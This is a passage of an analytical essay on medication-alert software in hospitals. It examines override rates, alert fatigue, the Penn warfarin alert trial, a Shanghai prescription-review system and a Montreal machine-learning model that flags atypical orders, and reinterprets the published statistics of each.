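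High override rates do not prove alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that clinicians with alert fatigue should dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. But outpatient clinicians in Boston overrode 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts, 60.2% of interaction alerts and 85% of formulary alerts. Reviewers disapproved most of the interaction overrides, and Ray and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have misjudged those alerts in particular. If so, stating the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts. The argument is not conclusive, since clinicians could also learn to dismiss one type of alert on sight while still reading the others.

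Interviews identify timing as another cause of overrides, one that logs barely capture. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record to do something else. One said that the alerts in their system were too ineffective to rely on, "so there’s no fatigue involved". That clinician presumably has a high override rate without having alert fatigue.

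### What the pharmacist receives

In many hospitals, when a prescriber overrides an alert, the order goes to a pharmacist, whose software may show the same alert again. The prescriber's decision changes how likely that second alert is to be true. In the earlier example, 1,000 orders produced 135 flags, of which 40 were true. If the prescribers read the flags carefully, fix 30 of the 40 real problems, and override the other 10 along with 90 of the 95 false flags, the pharmacist receives 100 overridden alerts, of which only 10 are true. Precision has fallen from 30% to 10%, although the software is the same.

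If the prescribers instead click through every alert without reading it, the pharmacist receives all 135 flags, of which 30% are true. A pharmacist who assumes that the doctor has considered the matter will then be far too relaxed. The pharmacist cannot tell from an overridden alert whether the prescriber considered it, unless the prescriber explains the decision.

Prescribers seldom explain their overrides well. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals, where the pharmacist verifying an order also received the prescriber's reason for the override. Prescribers had to type a reason when overriding a warning about a "critical" interaction, but 53% of these reasons were blank, possibly because the software accepted a single space as an answer. Two pharmacists on the research team rated a reason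 as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to limit the harm. Of all the critical overrides, including those with blank reasons, 20% had a useful reason.

One of the most common reasons prescribers gave for overriding a warning was that the patient had already been taking the combination. The pharmacist would still have to phone the prescriber unless the prescriber had added that the patient tolerated it. The researchers did not track what the pharmacists did next, but they suspected that pharmacists let many interactions pass for fear of "crying wolf" too often.

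Elsewhere, the pharmacist may not see the reason for an override. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that override reasons were often invisible to other users, even though some of them deferred to another party. According to Van der Sijs and colleagues, one reason doctors wrongly override alerts is that they trust a later pharmacy check, which might not exist. The doctor and pharmacist can then each rely on the other to catch an error, as the nurse in San Francisco relied on both.

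Few studies compare the professions directly. The Hospitalist reported on a review of nearly 30,000 medication orders in which physicians overrode 54% of allergy warnings, pharmacists 55% and nurses 61%. Pharmacists were therefore no more likely than physicians to heed the warnings, but these rates don't show whether their overrides were better justified. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital turned off irrelevant interaction alerts.

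Community pharmacists have been studied even less. The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* took place in hospitals and clinics, not community pharmacies. The report on the veterans' hospitals cites earlier research in which community pharmacists overlooked interaction alerts because there were so many and so few were relevant. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports interviews in which community pharmacists, hospital pharmacists and doctors looked at the 20 interaction alerts that appeared most often at an Australian teaching hospital. These interviews can reveal how pharmacists reason, but what pharmacists say about a picture of an alert may differ from what they do when customers are waiting.

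The results for prescribers don't carry over easily to community pharmacists. A community pharmacist works from someone else's prescription and may not know whether the prescriber saw a warning. The pharmacist also usually has to reach the doctor before changing the prescription, whereas a doctor can change an order on the screen. An override by a community pharmacist may therefore mean that the alert was unimportant, that the pharmacist knew the patient, or that the pharmacist couldn't reach the doctor.

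### What an override rate leaves out

The mix of alerts can change an override rate even when clinicians' behavior stays the same. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders, for an overall rate of 33%. Excluding reminders from the count would raise the overall interception rate to 56% without making any prescription safer.

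Reviewing whether overrides were appropriate is better than just counting them, but the reviewers are clinicians too, often from the same institution as the prescribers. They may share local habits or give a colleague the benefit of the doubt. The two pharmacists in the later intensive care study agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.28 when reviewers in Seoul judged doctors' responses. High agreement means that reviewers applied the written criteria in the same way, but the criteria could still be wrong. The gap between 12% and 68.2% for Boston's interaction overrides suggests that results may depend heavily on the criteria used.

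Researchers tend to examine only overrides, so they miss the commission errors that clinicians make by following false alerts. A hospital that tries to lower its override rate might cause more of these errors.

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten dealt with override rates but only three with whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it was based only on the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would distinguish fatigue from sensible dismissal of alerts, but it would require expert review of many alerts over a long period. It would also miss fatigue in a hospital where staff were already ignoring alerts when the baseline was set.

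None of these measures includes errors that raised no alert. In the example of 1,000 orders, the software missed 10 of the 50 problems, and an override study would leave out those 10. If the hospital made its software less sensitive, the number of alerts and perhaps the override rate would fall, but more errors would go unflagged. To detect those errors, researchers would have to check a sample of orders that raised no alert.

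## Warnings that changed prescribing

Researchers can test whether warnings reduce errors by giving the warnings to some doctors and not to others, and comparing what they prescribe. An override rate doesn't show this, because it leaves out what doctors would have prescribed without the warnings.

### An alert that almost blocked the order

In August 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Its brand names include Septra, the drug in the San Francisco overdose. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that pharmacists at the university's hospital already phoned clinicians who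 ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

The team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to receive either the new alert or the usual phone call. The alert was close to a hard stop. It blocked the order and displayed a message that the hospital prohibited the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the clinician had to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could bypass the block without calling only if they entered that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immunity. They used this exemption for just seven alerts.

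The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of 194 alerts in the alert group and 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert. After adjustment, clinicians who got the alert were 88% less likely to reorder. That number must describe odds, because the unadjusted probability of a reorder only halved, from 86.5% to 43%.

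The 10-minute limit probably favoured the alert, which appeared at once, whereas a pharmacist's call could easily have come later. A control clinician who cancelled the order after a call half an hour later would still have counted as a failure. The trial therefore shows that the alert stopped many orders immediately, but it is less informative about how many fewer patients ended up taking both drugs.

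### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month. The board stopped the trial after about six months because of what those checks found.

In the alert group, one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it to prevent infection, as they should have. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm.

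Alerts involved only 52 patients in the alert group, so the delays affected about one in 13 of those patients. Some patients in the control group may also have had delays, but the researchers were looking for delays caused by the alert, so their count can't be used to compare the two groups.

The trial's main measure counted these cases as successes because it treated every abandoned order as a desirable response, even if the patient needed the drug. Abandoning a necessary order because of a warning is a commission error, and the researchers found these errors only because they looked for them separately.

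The underlying problem was that the rule checked only whether the two drugs would overlap. It didn't account for how badly the patient needed the antibiotic, whether another would work, or whether the doctor had already arranged extra blood tests. A doctor who knows these things can click past an ordinary alert, but a near block requires a phone call, which a busy resident may put off. The wording may have made this worse, because clinicians ordering warfarin saw an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic, and only those ordering the antibiotic saw any mention of calling the pharmacy.

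Whether a block is worthwhile depends partly on the alert's precision, *p*. Suppose that changing an ordinary alert to a block stops an extra share *b* of the mistaken orders, each of which would have caused harm *H* on average. It also stops or delays an extra share *d* of the justified orders, at an average harm of *D*. The block does more good than harm if

*p* × *b* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *D*.

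If only 10% of alerts are right and the block affects mistaken and justified orders equally, it does more good than harm only if a mistaken order is more than nine times as harmful as delaying a justified one. A block on a 39-fold overdose is easy to justify because almost every such order is a mistake. The warfarin alert is harder to judge. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether its benefits outweighed its harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs to see what happened to them.

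Other alerts have had similar side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But it also mentions that surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

Hospitals can also raise precision by showing fewer alerts. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* describes a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. Doctors in the trial saw alerts only for the most dangerous interactions. Staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This outcome is more useful than a 10-minute response because it measures what patients received.

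### Reminders, warnings and blocks in Shanghai

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a rule-based system with three levels of alert at the Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai. Doctors can ignore a reminder, but after a warning they must revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it. After a mandatory alert, they must revise it. In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions, or 4.84% of the total.

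Doctors were far more likely to go ahead after the milder alerts, but the type of problem may also have mattered. The system intercepted 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, 44% of those flagged for quantity, and under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. But the hospital had set most dose and quantity alerts as warnings and downgraded the diagnosis alerts to reminders. The statistical model did not include alert level, so the results cannot show whether doctors take dose alerts more seriously or find them harder to ignore because most were warnings.

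When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them any prescription that a doctor had defended with a written reason. If the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. Pharmacists received only 1,384 prescriptions and did not answer about a fifth of them in time. They approved 80% of those they decided on, which suggests that most of the doctors' reasons were sound.

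Pharmacists objected to 220 prescriptions for which doctors had already rejected the software's warning, and the doctors accepted 160 of these objections (73%). The pharmacists' objections were probably more persuasive than the software's warnings partly because they were more selective. Pharmacists read the doctor's reason for rejecting the warning and let most prescriptions pass.

One rule, for the allergy nasal spray mometasone, accounted for 37% of all the interceptions. Children aged 3 to 11 should have one spray in each nostril, but the ordering system filled in a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays per nostril, so children were prescribed twice the recommended dose. The review system treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, so it flagged only two to four mometasone prescriptions a month.

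Pharmacists noticed the mismatch and changed the rule in April 2024. In May, the software flagged 3,022 mometasone prescriptions. Over the year, the system intercepted 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason, presumably because the correction was simple and doctors had never meant to choose the higher dose. Without the mometasone flags, the hospital's interception rate would have been 24% instead of 33%. The rule also explains why interceptions were more common for young and male patients, since the children it flagged were under seven on average and 63% were boys.

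Both this problem and the San Francisco overdose began with a dose field whose meaning was unclear. In Shanghai the warning software also misread the field, so doctors had no alert to override. Correcting the default would have prevented the error, but the new rule left doctors to correct it thousands of times.

The study reports that the share of "rational" prescriptions rose from 95.23% to 96.79%. The researchers calculated the first figure from all prescriptions and the second after removing the intercepted ones, so they were not comparing prescribing before and after the hospital adopted the system. The share would have risen even if every interception had been a mistake. The study had no control group and did not track patient outcomes, so it shows which alerts stopped prescriptions but not how much safer patients were.

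### Fewer risky combinations among 1,700 doctors

A larger study of warnings appeared in September 2026. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, reported that Xiaodan Shao, Vivek Choudhary and Arnab Majumdar of Nanyang Business School in Singapore analysed about 2.8 million prescriptions by some 1,700 doctors. As a doctor wrote a prescription, software compared the new drug with those the patient was already taking and warned of any danger. The newspaper says errors fell by 8.6%.

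The researchers counted only risky drug combinations as errors, so the figure does not cover wrong doses or allergies. The figure also depends on how they decided which combinations were risky. If they used the list that triggered the warnings, they would have counted as errors some combinations that a doctor had good reason to prescribe. The newspaper calls the software AI, but a program using a simple list of interacting drugs could do everything the newspaper describes.

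The newspaper gives two versions of the main result. The first article says doctors' errors fell by 8.6%, while Amar Ujala's *डिजिटल साथी* says doctors identified and corrected 8.6% of potential errors. The second version would leave out any errors that doctors avoided before a warning appeared. The first article also says doctors corrected 2.8 million prescriptions, but that must be the number analysed.

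*Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, by Shao and Choudhary, appears to describe the same research. Its subtitle calls the study a field experiment, in which researchers introduce a change in a real workplace and compare the results with what happens without it. Neither newspaper article describes the comparison. If the researchers chose at random which doctors received warnings, there would be good evidence that the warnings caused the 8.6% fall. If every doctor received them at once, a new guideline or a change in the patients could also explain it.

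Doctors with many patients benefited most. *डिजिटल साथी* plausibly suggests that they find it hard to keep track of every patient's existing drugs. *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors* (2021) examined presumed errors flagged by machine-learning software at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Its co-author Gidi Stein told ISRAEL21c, in *Physician burnout, inexperience cause prescription errors*, that long shifts with heavy workloads led to more errors. Stein has a commercial interest in this finding because he runs MedAware, whose software looks for such errors.

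This is consistent with Ancker and colleagues' finding that the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how often they accepted alerts. Suppose a busy doctor prescribes 20 risky combinations per 1,000 prescriptions, a less busy one prescribes 10, and both accept a tenth of their warnings. The busy doctor then avoids two errors per 1,000 prescriptions, and the other avoids one.

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, enrolled 146 clinicians to test an alert about the risks of antipsychotic drugs for patients with dementia. If a clinician went ahead after seeing the alert, the system set a lower dose and shorter course by default. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?* reports that prescribing did not fall significantly overall, but that the alert was more effective for clinicians who usually prescribed more of these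 drugs. With only 139 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest overall effect.

The timing of the Nanyang warnings may also have helped. In a trial in the US Military Health System, pharmacists emailed clinicians about patients taking opioids together with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Randomized Trial Tests E-mail Alerts to Stop Risky Opioid Prescribing* reports that the emails had no detectable effect. They came after the decision to prescribe, when changing the treatment takes more work. But opioids are hard to stop for other reasons too, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

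### What doctors learn from alerts

In the Nanyang study, doctors at first changed their prescriptions in response to warnings. Later, according to Amar Ujala, they began to avoid risky combinations before any warning appeared. To establish this, researchers would need to record each doctor's first choice of drug. If risky first choices became rarer only among doctors who received warnings, those doctors probably learned from them.

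An effective alert can seem to be failing once doctors have learned from it. For example, a hypothetical group of doctors enters 100 risky drug combinations a month, 30 by oversight and 70 for good reasons. They heed the 30 warnings about oversights and override the others, so the override rate is 70%. After a few months, they learn to avoid 20 of the 30 oversights. They now enter 80 risky combinations, heed 10 warnings and override the same 70, so the override rate rises to 87.5%. A hospital that tracked only this rate might conclude that the doctors had alert fatigue.

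Something similar could have happened in Strom's trial, where the share of desirable responses was highest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert was starting to lose its effect. If the clinicians had been learning instead, the alert group should have triggered fewer alerts than the control group, but it triggered more (194 against 148). Although repeated attempts at a blocked order may have inflated the alert group's total, more clinicians also triggered alerts in that group (55 against 45).

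In Shanghai, flags for the nasal spray fell from 3,022 in May 2024 to an average of about 1,840 a month for the rest of the year, calculated from the published totals. Some doctors may have learned to change the default dose, but allergies are seasonal, which could also explain the drop. The hospital was still finding the error many times a day.

Doctors could learn bad habits from alerts as well. Li and Zhou studied doctors whose record system, Practice Fusion, had shown them a biased alert about treating pain. In their model, each encounter with the alert moves a doctor's beliefs a little further towards prescribing opioids, so the habit could outlast the alert. Doctors could also learn from an alert meant to protect patients to avoid a drug even for those who need it, and an override rate would not reveal this either.

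### How errors can fall when doctors override most alerts

An 8.6% fall in errors is compatible with the override rates of around 90% in other studies. If every risky combination raises an alert and doctors heed 8.6% of the alerts, errors fall by 8.6% and the override rate is 91.4%. More generally, if doctors learn to avoid a share *l* of errors in advance, the software flags a share *r* of the rest, and doctors heed a share *a* of those flags, then

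fall in errors = 1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *ra*).

If doctors avoid 5% of errors through learning and alerts catch 80% of the rest, errors fall by 8.8% even when doctors override 95% of valid alerts. In a large health system where 2% of 2.8 million prescriptions would otherwise contain a risky combination, an 8.6% fall would prevent about 4,800 of them.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, also found that medication warnings reduced errors despite high override rates. It rated the evidence as moderate for fewer errors and low for fewer injuries. This difference matters particularly for interaction alerts, because some of the drug combinations that doctors avoid after a warning would never have hurt the patient. The combined trials of these alerts in Holbrook and colleagues' review showed a change in prescribing but no clear reduction in harm.

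## Flags for single drugs or whole medication lists: a Montreal hospital

The alerts described so far mostly concern one drug or one pair of drugs, so the pharmacist knows which orders to examine. Software can also flag a patient's whole medication profile as unusual, but the pharmacist then has to find what in it is unusual.

In 2020, pharmacists at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child teaching hospital in Montreal, tried flags on individual medication orders and on patients' whole medication lists, or profiles. Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, found that a machine-learning model identified unusual profiles more accurately than unusual orders, at least by the standard measures. Most of the pharmacists who discussed the model in focus groups still preferred flags on individual orders.

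### How the model scores a profile

The model learned from 2.8 million of the hospital's own prescribing orders from 2005 to 2018, from which the researchers derived about 1.06 million profiles. Nobody had labelled these orders as right or wrong, so the model could learn only which drugs patients at the hospital usually took together. During the study, the team retrained it every month on the latest ten years of data.

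Each profile went into the model as a row of ones and zeros. Each position stood for a drug in a particular dosage form, such as a tablet or a liquid, and held a one if the patient was taking it. An encoder network compressed the row into 64 numbers, and a decoder tried to rebuild the row from them. The training data contained more than 4,000 drugs, too many for 64 numbers to record every possible combination, so the network learned to rebuild common combinations well and rare ones badly.

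Suppose a woman who has just had a caesarean is taking two common painkillers, a laxative and an epilepsy drug that few such patients take. The decoder might rebuild her medication profile with everything except the epilepsy drug. The software flags any order that is in the original profile but not in the rebuilt one (Thibault, Snell and Durand, 2020, *Unsupervised identification of atypical medication orders*).

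To score the whole profile, the software passes the rebuilt row through another encoder, which produces 64 numbers of its own. If *z* stands for the numbers from the original profile and *ẑ* for those from the rebuilt one, then

anomaly score = 0.8 × L1(*z*, *ẑ*) + 0.2 × L2(*z*, *ẑ*),

where L1 measures the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers and L2 the squared differences. A routine profile comes through the rebuilding almost unchanged, so its score is low.

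To turn this score into a flag, the researchers set a cut-off for each group of patients. They based it on the scores from the study's first two months, using Otsu's method, a standard formula that divides a set of numbers into a high group and a low group. They left the 699 profiles from those months out of the results for profiles.

The rows of ones and zeros contained no doses, routes or frequencies. One Septra tablet and 38½ Septra tablets would have produced the same row, so this model could not have flagged the San Francisco overdose. Hogue and colleagues left doses out because other methods could already find unusual doses, and they suggested combining those methods with theirs.

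### What the pharmacists rated

Between April and August 2020, 25 pharmacists rated orders for newly admitted patients, marking each as typical or atypical before they could see the model's output. An order was atypical if, in the pharmacist's experience, it did not fit usual prescribing patterns. A profile counted as atypical if it contained at least one atypical order. The software then displayed its predictions, and the pharmacist recorded whether they agreed with the prediction for the profile.

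An atypical order is not necessarily a mistake. Some pharmacists said they might have rated orders by whether they were clinically appropriate, not whether they were usual. The results therefore measure how often the model's output matched a pharmacist's opinion, and nobody knows how many of the atypical orders were errors.

That opinion may have depended on which pharmacist gave it. The researchers included each patient only once and did not report how often two pharmacists would have rated the same order alike. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013), a study at a Paris hospital, mentions "substantial disparity" in how its pharmacists analysed orders. The Paris team held training sessions to make the pharmacists' reviews more consistent before comparing them with the software's alerts. If pharmacists in Montreal varied as much, even an excellent model would have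 appeared to make many mistakes.

The results also depended heavily on the four pharmacists who worked in obstetrics and gynaecology. They rated the nursery's orders too, and together they supplied 59% of the order ratings and 49% of the profile ratings.

### Two sets of results

The published counts make it possible to rebuild the main results:

| | Pharmacist rated atypical | Pharmacist rated typical | Total |
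|---|---|---|---|
| **Orders flagged** | 166 | 304 | 470 |
| **Orders not flagged** | 465 | 11,536 | 12,001 |
| **Profiles flagged** | 195 | 201 | 396 |
| **Profiles not flagged** | 66 | 894 | 960 |

Pharmacists had rated 166 of the 470 flagged orders as atypical, a precision of 35%. The model missed about three-quarters of the 631 atypical orders, for a recall of 26%. For profiles, precision was 49% (195 of 396) and recall was 75% (195 of 261).

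Hogue and colleagues concluded that the model performed poorly on orders and satisfactorily on profiles. This is a fair description of recall, but the comparison of precision is misleading because 19.2% of profiles were atypical, compared with only 5.1% of orders. A typical patient had about six orders, any one of which could make the profile atypical. At these rates, flags placed at random would have had a precision of about 5% for orders and 19% for profiles. The model's order flags were right seven times as often as random flags, and its profile flags only 2.6 times as often.

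The researchers' preferred summary measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, has the same problem. It averages a model's precision over all possible cut-offs, and it was 0.25 for orders and 0.60 for profiles. Random flags would score about 0.05 and 0.19, so the model scored about five times as high as chance on orders and three times as high on profiles.

The model had higher recall for profiles, but it also flagged a larger share of them (29%, compared with 3.8% of orders). Flagging more orders would have raised recall for orders too, with some loss of precision. The developers had aimed to flag about 10% of orders, because pharmacists in an earlier in-house study had considered about that many atypical. The share was probably lower in 2020 because more than half of the orders came from obstetrics and gynaecology, where prescribing follows predictable patterns.

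Profile flags were also judged by a looser standard. If a pharmacist thought one drug was odd and the model gave the profile a high score because of a different drug, the flag still counted as correct. An order flag had to match the pharmacist's rating of that order.

Accuracy varied widely between departments. Hogue and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. For orders, the score ranged from 0.13 in neonatal intensive care to 0.45 in surgery, the only department where the model scored higher on orders than on profiles. The neonatal score may be low because atypical orders were rare there, since Thibault and colleagues had listed neonatal intensive care among the departments with the most predictable prescribing. Some department scores are based on very little data, such as the 19 profiles that one pharmacist rated in paediatric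 intensive care.

### Why pharmacists might prefer order flags

Nine of the 15 pharmacists in the focus groups preferred order flags. The pharmacists did not know that the model had scored better on profiles. Even if each pharmacist had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been a 30% chance of at least nine choosing order flags. The result is therefore better evidence that pharmacists disagreed about the two kinds of flag than that pharmacists in general favour one of them.

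Still, the preference makes sense, because an order flag identifies the drug to look at. A pharmacist following order flags had to look at an average of 2.8 orders to find an atypical one. A pharmacist following profile flags had to open two profiles to find an atypical one, or about 12 orders at six per profile. The real number was probably higher, since a profile with more drugs has more chances to be unusual.

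If a pharmacist finds nothing odd in a flagged profile, they cannot tell whether the model was wrong or they overlooked something. With a flag on a single order, they can at least decide whether that drug makes sense for the patient.

Profile flags are more useful for deciding whose medication to review first. Thibault and colleagues designed the model for this purpose, because pharmacists spend much of their time reviewing profiles with no problems. The focus groups also thought the model could help them prioritise patients. In *Hospital Pharmacists' opinions on a risk prediction tool*, ten pharmacists in Brighton, England, looked at five example patients, each with a single risk score, and also thought the score could help them prioritise.

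Prioritising is safe only if pharmacists eventually read the other profiles too. If the Montreal pharmacists had read only the flagged profiles, they would have skipped 71% of all profiles and missed 66 of the 261 atypical ones. A hospital would need to know how many of those 66 contained a dangerous error before deciding whether the work saved justified missing them.

Pharmacists preferred order flags, but the focus groups showed a lack of trust in the order predictions, according to Hogue and colleagues. Designers of pill-checking software have used focus groups to learn what pharmacists want from a display, but focus groups cannot show which display helps pharmacists find more errors. To learn that, the hospital would have had to give order flags to some pharmacists and profile flags to others, and compare the problems they found.

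### Order flags as a safeguard

The pharmacists distrusted the order predictions but were happy to use them as a safeguard against missing an unusual order. A pharmacist using them this way could either review every order as usual and then look at any flags that remained unexplained, or take less care over orders that had no flag.

Taking less care with unflagged orders would be a mistake, because the absence of a flag was almost uninformative. Pharmacists rated 5.1% of all orders as atypical, compared with 3.9% of unflagged orders. A pharmacist who examined only the flagged orders would have missed 465 of the 631 atypical ones. Missing any that were also real errors would be an omission error.

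The absence of a profile flag was more informative. Pharmacists considered about 81% of all profiles typical, compared with 93% of unflagged profiles. Still, one unflagged profile in 15 contained an order that the pharmacist considered atypical.

When a pharmacist reviews every order first, the model's value as a safeguard depends on how many unusual orders it flags that the pharmacist overlooked. The Montreal study could not count these because it used the pharmacists' own ratings as the correct answers. It counted an unusual order that a pharmacist had overlooked as one of the 304 false flags if the model flagged it, and as one of the 11,536 orders the model got right if it did not. The recall of 26% therefore applies only to orders that pharmacists had noticed without help and did not need the model to catch.

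Some of the 304 flags may have marked atypical orders that the pharmacists overlooked, and their number can be roughly estimated. Suppose the pharmacists overlooked one in 20 of the truly atypical orders. They found 631, so they would have overlooked about 33. If the model's recall was the same for these, it flagged about nine of them, and a pharmacist using the flags as a backup would have had to check about 34 of the 304 flags for each useful one. If the pharmacists overlooked one in five, they missed about 158 orders and the model flagged around 42 of them, so about one in seven of the 304 flags would have been useful.

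The recall for overlooked orders could easily have differed from 26%. The pharmacist and the model might both miss an order because it resembles a common one. But pharmacists also overlook things when they are tired or hurried, and the model's accuracy does not depend on the length of the shift. Hogue and colleagues cite earlier research in which pharmacists made more errors when they had to verify more prescriptions in a shift. The model may therefore be more useful as a safeguard on a busy day than in a study where pharmacists must rate every order carefully.

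It would also have added little work for pharmacists. The 304 flags amounted to one for every 41 orders, while the emergency department in Seoul had roughly one alert for every ten. A pharmacist who verified 300 orders would have had about seven extra flags to review. At that rate, even a precision of 3% might be acceptable if some of the overlooked orders were dangerous.

In the focus groups, pharmacists said the model helped identify errors in dosage form, which suggests it could find actual mistakes. Its input distinguished one form of a drug from another, so a tablet ordered for a newborn, for instance, would stand out among the liquids and injections that newborns usually get. The researchers did not report how many such errors there were. They could have measured the safeguard's value by asking other pharmacists, who did not know which orders had flags, to review the 304 orders again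 along with a sample of unflagged ones.

### Agreement after the predictions appeared

The pharmacists agreed with the model more often after they saw its predictions. Their original ratings matched the model's for 1,089 of the 1,356 profiles (80%). Afterwards, they agreed with it on 1,185 (87%).

| | Agreed before | Agreed after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **396 flagged profiles** | 195 | 263 | +68 |
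| **960 unflagged profiles** | 894 | 922 | +28 |

The changes are net figures, because some pharmacists may have moved away from the model's answer while others moved towards it. Pharmacists changed their rating from typical to atypical for at least 68 of the 201 flagged profiles they had first rated typical, and from atypical to typical for at least 28 of the 66 unflagged profiles they had first rated atypical.

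The pharmacists may have been correcting their own mistakes. A flag could have prompted them to look at a profile again and notice an odd drug. The model's output also deserved some weight, because the question was whether a profile was usual for the hospital. A pharmacist who has worked in one department for a few years may find a drug strange even if colleagues elsewhere in the hospital prescribe it every week.

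They may instead have been deferring to the model. Agreeing took no effort, whereas pharmacists who disagreed might have felt they needed a reason. Their answers also had no consequences, since they were only recording opinions for the researchers. If the model was wrong about the 28 unflagged profiles, the pharmacists who gave up their doubts made much the same mistake as the nurse in San Francisco, who suspected an overdose until the scanner accepted the packet.

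The change in the question could also explain part of the shift. Before the predictions appeared, the pharmacists rated individual orders, and the researchers labelled a profile atypical if any order in it was rated atypical. Afterwards, the pharmacists rated the profile as a whole. A pharmacist could therefore appear to have changed their mind when they hadn't, because they thought that one drug was unusual but the profile was otherwise routine, or that every drug was ordinary but the combination was strange.

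If all 68 changes on flagged profiles were corrections, the pharmacists had at first overlooked more than a fifth of the atypical profiles, and the flags were an excellent safeguard. If all 68 were deference, the pharmacists deferred to false flags about a third of the time, even though they had just rated every order in the profile themselves.

The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it had no independent judgement of the profiles and no comparison group. The researchers could have shown some pharmacists random flags. If the pharmacists had agreed with those almost as often as with the real ones, deference would have been the likely cause. The researchers could also have asked another group to judge each profile again without seeing any predictions, which would have shown how much of the shift came from a second look or a different question.

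Agreement after the display is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy. Using it raised the apparent precision for profiles from 49% to 66% and recall from 75% to 87%, although the model had flagged the same profiles. The abstract of the journal version, *Pharmacists’ perceptions of a machine learning model* (2021), gives only the lower figures. The Paris researchers avoided the problem by storing their software's alerts in a log that the pharmacists could not see, but this meant they could not study how pharmacists responded.

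### Since 2020

No other hospital appears to have published a replication of the Montreal study. A replication would require a new model, because the original learned one hospital's prescribing habits and Hogue and colleagues did not expect it to work elsewhere. *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model* illustrates this difficulty with a different model, which researchers developed in Taiwan to find drugs that did not match a patient's recorded problems and then tested on American records. Two versions of the model disagreed most often about opioids, which doctors in the two countries prescribe differently.

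Other anomaly detectors have had better results. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, lists one with 61% precision and 90% recall on 563,171 prescriptions, as well as outlier alerts that hospitals have put into live use. The detector's developers tested it on their own data, and its definition of an atypical prescription may have been easier to meet, so the figures don't show that it would have done better in Montreal.

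The Montreal model was a small network that used only a list of drugs, so newer software may well be more accurate. A model that also used the patient's diagnosis, age and test results could recognise many unusual orders as reasonable. But as long as about 95% of orders are typical, the absence of a flag will add little reassurance unless recall is much higher than 26%. With the same specificity and a recall of 90%, an unflagged order would be typical 99.5% of the time.

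### Shorter and more personal alerts

Grant, Marrero-Polanco and colleagues (2024) at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, studied what an alert about a single drug should contain. In their paper, *Pharmacogenomic augmented machine learning in electronic health record alerts*, 305 doctors, nurses and physician assistants imagined prescribing the antidepressant citalopram and then rated three alerts. A generic alert, like those in current record systems, warned that variation in one gene can change the drug's effects. A short individualised alert gave the predicted chance that the drug would work for the patient. A longer version also listed the genes behind the prediction.

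The clinicians rated each alert's usability on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The short individualised alert scored 76, the longer one 62 and the generic one 56. Everyone saw the generic alert first, so its low score could partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task. The researchers showed the two individualised alerts in random order, which makes the 14-point gap between them more reliable. Adding the genes evidently made the alert less usable, and several clinicians commented that they did not know what the genes were.

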